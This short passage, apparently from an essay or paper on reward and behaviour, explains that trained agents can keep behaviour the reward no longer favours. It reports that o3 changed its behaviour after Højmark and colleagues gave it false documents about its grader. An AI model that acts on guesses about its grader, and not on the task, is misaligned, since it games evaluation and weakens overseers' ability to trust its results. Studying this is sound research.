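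Once training stops and the agent moves to a new environment, the optimal policy there describes only what the reward favours, not necessarily what the agent will do. The agent that runs to the right will keep running to the right. If training resumes in the new environment, the reward can start to correct this behaviour.

A language model that reasons about its grader acts on what it believes the reward to be. The documents that Højmark and colleagues gave to o3 were false, but the model's behaviour still changed. The reward function that the designer wrote therefore predicts such a model's behaviour only as far as the model has guessed it correctly.
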